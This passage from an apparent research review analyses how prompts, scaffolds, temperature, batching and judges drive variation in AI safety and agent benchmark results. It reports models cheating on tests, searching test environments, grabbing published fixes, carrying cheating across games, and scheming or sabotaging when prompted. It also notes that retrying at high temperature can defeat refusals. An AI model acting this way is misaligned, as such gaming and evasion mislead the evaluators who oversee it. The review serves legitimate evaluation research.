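Each model attempted each challenge once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four challenges. With no instruction, Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 challenges and Grok 4.20 on 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the severe prompt, Opus cheated on none and Grok on 10. An evaluator who tested the models only without an instruction would have had no reason to expect the gap under the severe prompt.

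The paper doesn't report shares of variance, but they can be calculated from its results. When the severe prompt is compared with no instruction, the prompt accounts for 45% of the variation in the number of challenges on which each model cheated, the model for 34%, and the interaction between them, which includes chance, for 21%. If cheating varies between runs as much as success does, chance would explain a little over a quarter of that 21%. These shares are based on totals for each model, so they aren't comparable with Gringras's, which are based on individual answers.

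The severe prompt also changed how models cheated. Cases involving web searches fell from 161 to 25, while cases of searching the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched the environment before began to do so. Removing web access would have blocked only the web searches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, was also the first-stage judge, although software checks and human reviewers provided some protection against bias.

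Prompts sometimes have a smaller effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. A prompt stressing valid results reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points. The models differed much more, with Claude Opus 4.6 cheating in 76.1% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in only 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is misleading because 99 of its 178 judged runs produced no experimental results. Among the runs that did, it cheated in 46.8%. A scaffold that helped Kimi finish more tasks could therefore make it appear less safe, even if it cheated no more often in the runs that produced results.

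A scaffold's memory can also affect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that agents that had started cheating tended to continue when they kept a memory from one game to the next. A test that resets the agent after each game would miss this. Most of the models also cheated more as the games became harder, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on altered versions of easier programming tasks. The effect of difficulty may depend on whether an honest solution exists, since the altered tasks had none.

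The available results on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its operators, also depend on the prompt. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own alignment research software, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to be more goal-directed or more aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. They seldom suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of the prompts encouraging agency. Some of the difference between prompts could therefore reflect how the models behave when they suspect a test.

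## In agent benchmarks, does the model or the scaffold explain more?

The largest sets of results that pair multiple models with multiple scaffolds come from benchmarks for AI agents, mostly about programming. These benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether it behaves safely. A scaffold could change what an agent refuses or how it cheats without changing its success rate, so the shares for models and scaffolds in this section are not estimates of how much each affects safety. But the benchmarks cover dozens of models and scaffolds, while most safety studies test only a handful of scaffolds.

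Bulut's shares for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, depend heavily on which runs are included. Across all 166 runs, the model accounts for 53%, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. In the connected core of 35 runs, where models and scaffolds overlap, the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%, though with wide intervals.

### Why the scaffold's share falls in the connected core

Most models in the full data appear in only one scaffold. Suppose a run scores one unit of log-odds above average and is the only evidence about both its model and its scaffold. The statistical model splits that unit in proportion to the overall variance components, attributing 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pairing. If a company runs a strong new model only in its own unremarkable scaffold, the statistical model therefore attributes some of the new model's strength to the scaffold.

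The core leaves such runs out. Deleting a run because its model appears in no other scaffold may leave its scaffold with only one model, so that scaffold's remaining runs must be deleted too.

Misplaced credit explains only part of the change in shares. Moving variance from scaffolds to models would not change the total variance, but the total doubles, from 3.14 in the full data to 6.27 in the core. The scaffold's variance falls only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model's rises from 1.66 to 5.11. The ten models in the core therefore seem to differ more in ability than the models in the full data do. If the model's variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the core would be 30% instead of 14%.

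Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, has less of this problem because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold. Across 143 runs, the model accounts for 88% of the variance in ability (interval 82% to 93%), the scaffold for 8% (4% to 14%) and their pairing for 4% (2% to 6%). In the connected core of 98 runs, the shares are 91%, 5% and 4%.

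Many models on Terminal-Bench also ran in the same reference scaffold, Terminus 2, so Bulut could check the model effects. He estimated them again without any Terminus 2 runs and compared them with how well 25 models did in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95, so estimates from a mixture of scaffolds closely matched the models' performance in a single common scaffold. However, teams choose which combinations of model and scaffold to submit to these leaderboards, and they may leave out the ones that work badly.

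### Do model and scaffold abilities simply add up?

If a better scaffold helps every model equally, an evaluator can predict how a new combination will perform from results for its parts. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use this assumption in the following formula:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

They test the formula by hiding some results and predicting them. One test compares it with a version that gives every combination of model and scaffold its own ability. Another predicts results for combinations whose model and scaffold had each appeared before, but never together. According to Bulut's summary, the model's ability and the scaffold's ability simply add together, with no interaction between particular pairs.

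Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed SWE-bench submissions and reached a different conclusion. Each of their nine comparisons took one scaffold's lead over another with one model and subtracted its lead with a second model. The result would be zero if the model and scaffold effects added up in percentage points. Six of the nine results differed significantly from zero, even after a correction for multiple tests. In one, an agent from the software company EPAM beat the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, and the two gaps differed by 75.5 of the 500 tasks.

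The significance test makes this reversal look more certain than it is. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues averaged these results and tested the difference by resampling the tasks, which ignores the variation between submissions. With GPT-4o, EPAM's agent trailed by about 60 tasks, so its average lead with Claude must have been about 15. The interaction would nearly disappear if EPAM had made only its weakest submission, and would be larger if it had made only its strongest.

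The evidence that model and scaffold effects simply add also has weaknesses. In two of the four benchmarks that Ge and colleagues used, every model ran in the same scaffold, so those results can't show whether models and scaffolds interact. Their measure of accuracy, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. It depends heavily on knowing which tasks are hard. Bulut found that predictions within a run had an AUC of 0.92, the same as predictions from each task's average success rate alone. A model and scaffold could therefore interact noticeably without lowering AUC much. Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive formula, which explained 98.9% of the variation between 20 combinations. But the formula had 16 parameters, enough to explain about 79% of the variation in random scores on average.

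Bulut's results lie between these two positions. Removing the pairing term makes the statistical model fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so the effects of model and scaffold don't strictly add, but the term is small. When the model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, the full statistical model predicted a new combination's success rate with an average error of 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Knowing the scaffold hardly helped, since averaging the same model's other runs gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9.

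The pairing term also includes chance, mistakes in the data and differences between scaffold versions. Two runs had faulty result files, one of which marked every task as a failure although the reported success rate was 69.6%. Leaving those two runs in would have raised the pairing's variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

Scaffold rankings change more easily than model rankings, because the differences between scaffolds are smaller. Bulut's data allowed 15 comparisons of a pair of models in the same two scaffolds. The order of the models reversed in only two of them, both with small gaps.

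### Experiments that run every combination

Researchers can avoid the gaps in leaderboards by running the combinations themselves. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or repairing a program. No scaffold was best for every model. They did not calculate shares of variance, but analysis of variance on their table of average scores gives these:

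| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Most of the interaction in the first row comes from one model, Qwen3.8-27B. It scored between 58 and 65 out of 100 in five scaffolds, but 26 in Goose and 34 in Nanobot. In Goose, it repeatedly called tools that Goose did not have, usually one for reading files. Other models read the same files through Goose's command line.

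Gemma-4-31B was much weaker than the other eight models, whose average scores are within 5 points of each other, so removing it sharply lowers the share of variation explained by the model. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task only once, so some of the interaction is due to chance, especially in the last row, where there is much less total variation.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the scaffold often affects results at least as much as the model does when tasks are long and the models are similar in ability. They tested three models with similar coding scores in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks. The simplest scaffold had no retries or checks, and the most elaborate one checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Changing only the scaffold moved the success rate by 8.5 to 13 points,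 while changing only the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models.

The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation in their scores, the model for 3%, and chance and the interaction between the two for 9%. The researchers chose similar models and deliberately different scaffolds, and do not claim that the ratio holds generally. Still, an operator choosing between equally capable models may gain more from improving a basic scaffold than from the choice of model.

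Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found the opposite with a much wider range of models. They ran eight models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for differences between benchmarks, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times that between the best and worst scaffold. This is a ratio of ranges, so it cannot be compared directly with the variance ratio of 7.8, which is equivalent to a standard deviation ratio of about 2.8.

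Each model in the comparison ran only in Terminus-2 and in its own developer's scaffold. So if Claude models do better in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, the results cannot show whether Claude Code is a better scaffold in general or suits Claude models in particular.

The medical experiment by Wang and colleagues has neither problem, because each of the five models ran three times in each of the five scaffolds. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the model accounts for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Much of the scaffold's effect came from whether the agent delivered an answer. One scaffold, for example, ran out of time on 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On two groups of tasks, the researchers compared the scaffolds using only questions that the same model had answered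 in all of them. Average scores then differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons, although the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points across all ten.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, directly tested whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model, using five models, three scaffolds and 139 questions that require tools such as web search. Each combination was due to attempt every question three times. The interaction between model and scaffold was highly significant (p < 0.0001), both when he counted attempts that failed for technical reasons as wrong and when he excluded those caused by a known software fault.

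The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in a simple ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points on those questions. The 28-point gap is uncertain, partly because the scaffolds differed in tools as well as structure. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 84% also excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service returned web pages. Counting these as wrong reduces it to about 70%.

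Whether the failed attempts are left out or counted as wrong can change which model scores higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69% in the ReAct loop and 75% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Opus scored lower than Gemini in the ReAct loop under both counting methods. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, Opus scored higher than Gemini if the failed attempts are left out, but lower if they count as wrong.

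### Scaffold changes compared with reruns

Repeating the same combination can also change its score, so some apparent scaffold effects may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used reruns as a yardstick. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. For each pair of runs, they counted the tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median results were:

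| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Scaffold | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

No scaffold was best overall. When repeated runs are averaged, the model accounts for about 96% of the variation in the number of hard tasks solved, and the scaffold's main effect accounts for less than 1%. The interaction between model and scaffold, together with the remaining chance variation, makes up the other 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was far ahead of the other models, but the model's share is still 86% when it is excluded.

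A single run can make a scaffold look worse than it is. On the 445 easier tasks that could be scored, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

Chance could also explain some of the reversals in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the order of two models changed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Within each scaffold, the best and worst of their three models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. If a rerun changes the result on 10% of tasks, the difference between two models' averages over two runs of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

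Liu and Han did find scaffold effects for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. The limit on response length is a likely cause. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the easier ones, so the effect depended on the tasks as well as the model.

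These three scaffolds are mature products, which may be why they differ so little. SWE-bench submissions go back to 2023 and include much simpler systems, and Liu and colleagues found a range of 29.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across nine scaffolds. Internet access may also matter. In early trials by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked access. Without such a block, a scaffold could score higher just because it makes the answer easier to find.

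### Models trained in one scaffold

Training can also create an interaction between model and scaffold. Developers often fine-tune models on transcripts of agents working in a particular scaffold, and the models may learn habits that suit only that scaffold. Liu and Han cite a 29-point drop when one such model moved to another scaffold, a figure from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), who compared fine-tuned models with their base models in *DCAS*. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two models trained on transcripts from the OpenHands scaffold, each listed below its base model.

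| | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |

Training improved the Nebius model by 24.5 points in OpenHands but by only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego did worse than its base model in OpenCode, which could not parse the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls. As a result, SWE-Lego trails the Nebius model by 27 points in OpenCode and leads it by 17 in mini-SWE-agent.

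Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the base models' scores vary less. They do vary less in percentage points, but they also start lower and have less room to fall. The odds of success for Qwen3-32B, a base model, are 4.7 times as high in its best scaffold as in its worst, compared with 3.9 times for the Nebius model and 12 times for SWE-Lego. Training on one scaffold can clearly create an interaction between model and scaffold, but a model without that training can also be sensitive to its scaffold. SWE-Lego also gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, its training scaffold, so the benefits of training are not always limited to the scaffold used in training.

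*CoTrace* (2026) reports a similar loss for a model trained together with a scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software faults, the base model solved 34.7% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and the version fine-tuned on example transcripts solved 24.7%. The fine-tuned version reached 35.0% in its own scaffold, mainly because it failed to submit a solution on 64 tasks there, compared with 155 in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator using only mini-SWE-agent would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model much less capable.

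Training in several scaffolds may reduce the problem. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates such training with steadier performance when the scaffold changes. But Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, one of the models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested, had learned from transcripts in many formats, and its score still fell from 50.5% in OpenHands to 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

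The strongest commercial models show less sign of this dependence. In the tests by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Anthropic's own Claude Code. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

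## How much is due to sampling settings and chance?

Liu and Han's agents got a different result on 13% of the hardest programming tasks when rerun with the same model and scaffold. This variation is due to chance. A sampling setting has an effect only if it changes the average over many runs. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 80% of a very large number of runs at temperature 0.3, and in 70% at temperature 1.0. The effect of temperature is 10 percentage points, while variation between runs at the same temperature is due to chance, as are differences between random seeds. An evaluator who sends the request only once at each temperature learns almost nothing about the effect of temperature or the amount of chance variation.

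### More items or more repeats?

Take a benchmark of n items and run each one k times. The model refuses each item with some probability. These probabilities average μ, and their variance from item to item is σ². Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the variance of the benchmark score:

variance = σ²/n + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk)

The variance of a model's average score has two parts. The first is between-item variance, which arises because another set of items would have been easier or harder. The second is within-item variance, the scatter of results on the same item. Repeating each item shrinks only the second part, while adding more items shrinks both.

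A model refuses 80% of requests on each of two invented benchmarks. On the borderline one, it refuses half of the items 60% of the time and the other half always, so the between-item variance σ² is 0.04 and the within-item variance averages 0.12. On the clear-cut one, it always refuses 80% of the items and never refuses the rest, so σ² is 0.16 and there is no within-item variance. With 100 borderline items and five runs of each, the variance of the measured refusal rate is 0.04/100 + 0.12/500 = 0.00064, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

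| Standard error (points) | Borderline items | Clear-cut items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run each | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 items, 5 runs each | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 500 items, 1 run each | 1.8 | 1.8 |

For the same 500 runs, new items give a smaller standard error than repeats on both benchmarks. Repeats are useful when no more items exist, or when the evaluator cares only about these particular items. In the second case, variation between items no longer adds to the standard error, and running each item five times instead of once cuts it from 3.5 points to 1.5 on the borderline benchmark.

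Repeats also help in comparisons between models. If the same items are hard for both models, most of the between-item variance cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Suppose a second model has the same μ and σ² on the borderline benchmark, and its refusal probabilities correlate at 0.9 with the first model's. The standard error of the difference is 5.0 points with one run of 100 items, 2.4 with five runs of those items, and 2.2 with one run of 500 items, so repeats do almost as well as new items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that within-item variance is typically the larger part of the noise in such differences. Those tests all scored correct answers, though, and safety tests with more clear-cut items would gain less from repeats.

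### Why a temperature of zero doesn't remove the problem

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next fragment (greedy decoding), which removes most of the scatter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Between-item variance is then 1/12 and within-item variance 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 100%. Within-item variance falls to zero, but between-item variance triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was between items at temperature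 0.2 and within items at 0.8, with about the same total.

This rounding can also move the average. If the chances of being right range from 33% to 100% instead, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, because the model is now always right on the questions it usually got right. Rounding might explain some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhang, Cai and Chen tested 50 times per item at temperature 0.7 and once at zero. On instruction-following tasks, where it usually succeeded, it scored 71.1% at 0.7 and 74.5% at zero. On reasoning puzzles, where it usually failed, it scored 29.0% at 0.7 and 24.8% at zero. But across four models and four benchmarks, scores at the two temperatures differed by less than 2 points in 12 of 16 comparisons.

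The variance formula can also show when scatter isn't just chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of school maths problems, it implies a gap of about 2.2 points between the best and worst of 50 runs, and the actual gap was 2.3. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, the implied gap is about 3 points, but the actual gap was 18.6. Something must have affected many items at once in at least one of Llama's runs, perhaps a technical fault. The residual in an analysis of variance would include this effect along with chance.

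Some operators can't choose a temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that temperature, top-p and a related setting, top-k, have no effect on the model. An evaluator can still measure how much results vary between runs, but not how much a lower temperature would reduce that variation.

### How often is a single refusal test wrong?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label.

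Temperature had a clearer effect on how much results varied between seeds than on the average result. Averaged over the models, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, where it made up 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that sampling at high temperature may produce less coherent text, which wouldn't make the models safer in any useful sense.

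For Llama 3.1 8B, he also checked how often one run, or the majority of three, matched the majority of all runs:

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| All four pooled | 92.5% | 95.1% |

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, which gives about 95% agreement in the pooled data. The October 2026 revision adds that one is enough at temperature zero, while high temperatures need more than three and pooled tests need ten. Even these agreement figures are somewhat too high, because the runs being checked also help decide the majority they are compared with. With only five runs at each fixed temperature, a request that the model refuses exactly half the time would still show 69% agreement for a single run.

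But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a 7.5% error rate on individual requests typically shifts the average refusal rate by much less than 7.5 points. If a single run differs from the usual label on 7.5% of requests, the average within-item variance is at most 0.075. Over 876 requests, chance gives the refusal rate a standard error of at most about 0.9 points. One run of a benchmark this size is therefore adequate for estimating the average refusal rate, but unreliable for predicting which requests a model will refuse.

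Stability also varied with the kind of request. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Many changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. When those two count as the same label, the average proportion of requests with a change falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

### Different answers at temperature zero

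Even at temperature zero, Llama gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. If two next fragments are almost equally probable, that small difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

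Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same multiplication. The order changes mainly because hosting services process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with the load, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Strictly speaking, batch size is a configuration setting, but evaluators using a commercial service can neither choose nor see it, so its effect ends up in the residual.

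In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an ICML workshop paper, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether varying the batch affects safety in particular, using three small models at temperature zero. Labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability questions, which suggested that refusals were unusually fragile.

His follow-up checks removed most of that difference. He read 63 of the apparent changes and found that 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, for example where a model had refused in different words. This lowered the overall rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected figure for capability questions. In a larger test with 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The models differed more from each other, with safety labels changing on between 0% and 2.39% of prompts. Models whose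 wording changed more under batching also tended to have more label changes (a correlation of 0.91).

To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 suspect prompts with ordinary serving software and again with a version whose calculations don't depend on the batch. The labels changed on 22 prompts with the ordinary software and on none with the batch-independent version. Batching therefore changes some refusals, but rarely. However, only one person reviewed the 63 changes, and the three models in the first test had no more than three billion parameters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

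Larsen's 7.8% at temperature zero looks much higher partly because he used three labels and counted a request if any of its five runs differed. His judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical.

### How large is chance as a share of variance?

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They used 10 prompts and took 100 samples from each model with each prompt, enough to separate chance from the interaction between model and prompt. Software rated how original each idea was, and the researchers counted the ideas.

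| | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Prompts made little difference to the number of ideas because none of them asked for more. The prompts that made a difference to originality gave the model a creative persona, suggested different fields to draw on, or told it to avoid obvious answers. Rephrasing the basic prompt or adding typing errors changed little.

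Chance explains less of the variation in originality than in the number of ideas, partly because of how the two are scored. A response's originality is an average over all its ideas, typically dozens, so much of the luck in single ideas cancels out before the analysis, whereas the number of ideas is a single count per response. If the researchers had analysed averages of 100 responses, chance's share of the variation in that count would have fallen from 34% to about 0.5%, and the model's share would have risen from 51% to 77%, even though the models' behaviour would have been the same.

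Haase and colleagues left every model at its provider's default settings. If one provider's default temperature is higher than another's, the effect on average scores counts as part of the model's share, and any extra scatter counts as chance. We therefore can't work out temperature's contribution from these shares.

### Why a small average effect can matter for rare harm

Temperature changes rare choices far more than common ones. Software divides the model's raw score for each possible next fragment by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. In a choice between two fragments, this divides the log-odds by the temperature, with these results:

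| Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 20% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 101 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the common fragment 1.7 times as likely and the rare one about 100 times as likely, although a top-p limit can exclude the rare fragment altogether. Real answers involve many choices of fragment, and a model that starts to comply may still refuse later.

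In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on refusals in seven open-weight models. They took requests that each model refused at temperature zero and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 2.0, a very high setting. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and didn't refuse, so a user could sometimes get past a refusal by retrying. If every request had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each try, about 57% would have lost it at least once. The failures therefore seem to cluster in certain requests, although some of the lost refusals were just incoherent text.

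An evaluation can miss very rare failures that are almost certain to occur in wide use. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1 request in 100,000 at a low temperature and 1 in 10,000 at a high one. The rates differ by 0.009 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 requests, an evaluator has a 90% chance of seeing no harmful responses even at the high temperature. The evaluator would then probably report that temperature explains none of the variance. Over a million requests, the model would produce about 10 harmful responses at the low temperature and about 100 at the high one.

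Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour. The chance of at least one harmful response to n requests is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The requests most likely to trigger a behaviour usually contribute most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The probabilities depend on the model and its sampling settings, so an operator who raises the temperature needs a new forecast.

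## How much of the variation comes from the test and the judge?

The measurement protocol can also change a score, even when the responses stay the same. New test requests do change the model's behaviour, but its weights and configuration stay the same. If two developers each test their own model with their own judge, a difference between the judges will look like a difference between the models. Bugs like the one in Gringras's answer-extraction code have the same effect, and differences between the software packages that run a benchmark can too.

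Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic scorers on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models to harmful requests. All eight agreed that 918 responses were harmless and 10 were harmful, so every disagreement came from the other 112. For one judge that rated responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Two of the scorers also disagreed about which model was worse:

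| Responses counted as harmful | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the human labelled harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human did not, and 32 of these were apparently refusals, many to requests about bombs or other weapons. Only OpenAI's tool shows a statistically significant gap between the models after correction for multiple tests, and the human labels come from one person. But a reader who saw only one scorer's results could not detect these errors.

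### Five sets of requests and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of a benchmark's requests from that of its scoring. They took five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, and divided each into its requests and its scorer. The scorer is the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. Thirteen open-weight models answered each request once, and all five scorers rated the same answers. Four of the models were general, such as Llama 3.1 8B, three were versions with refusals removed, and six were other fine-tunes, including some for finance and medicine.

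The table shows what happened when each scorer rated the answers to one benchmark's requests, those from ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking a usage policy | 29% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 45% |
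| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |

Three of these scorers (HEx-PHI, HarmEval and StrongREJECT) use the same judge model, GPT-4o mini, but their results range from 29% to 45%, so the judge's instructions and scale also affect the result. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer uses an older, smaller judge model and rates nearly everything unsafe, so its scores barely differ between the tested models.

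Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much a model's unsafe rate varied between scorers on the same requests, then how much it varied when they kept the scorer and changed the requests. The median standard deviation was 0.155 (15.5 percentage points) for changing the scorer and 0.099 for changing the requests. Squaring these figures gives a variance about 2.5 times as large for the scorer.

They call this result suggestive, because the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05). The gap was wider for the models with refusals removed and the specialist fine-tunes than for the general models. The 0.155 probably leaves out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, since including it would more than double the standard deviation of the average rates in the table. The models give new answers to each set of requests, so the 0.099 includes some chance variation that the comparison between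 scorers does not.

How much the scorers disagree also depends on the requests. The standard deviation between scorers averaged 0.197 on HarmEval's requests and 0.107 on StrongREJECT's. HarmEval selects requests for toxic wording, which often leads to borderline answers. StrongREJECT selects requests with specific answers that a judge can check. JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across sets of requests, with a standard deviation of 0.056. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold, but a scorer that rates few answers unsafe also has less room to vary.

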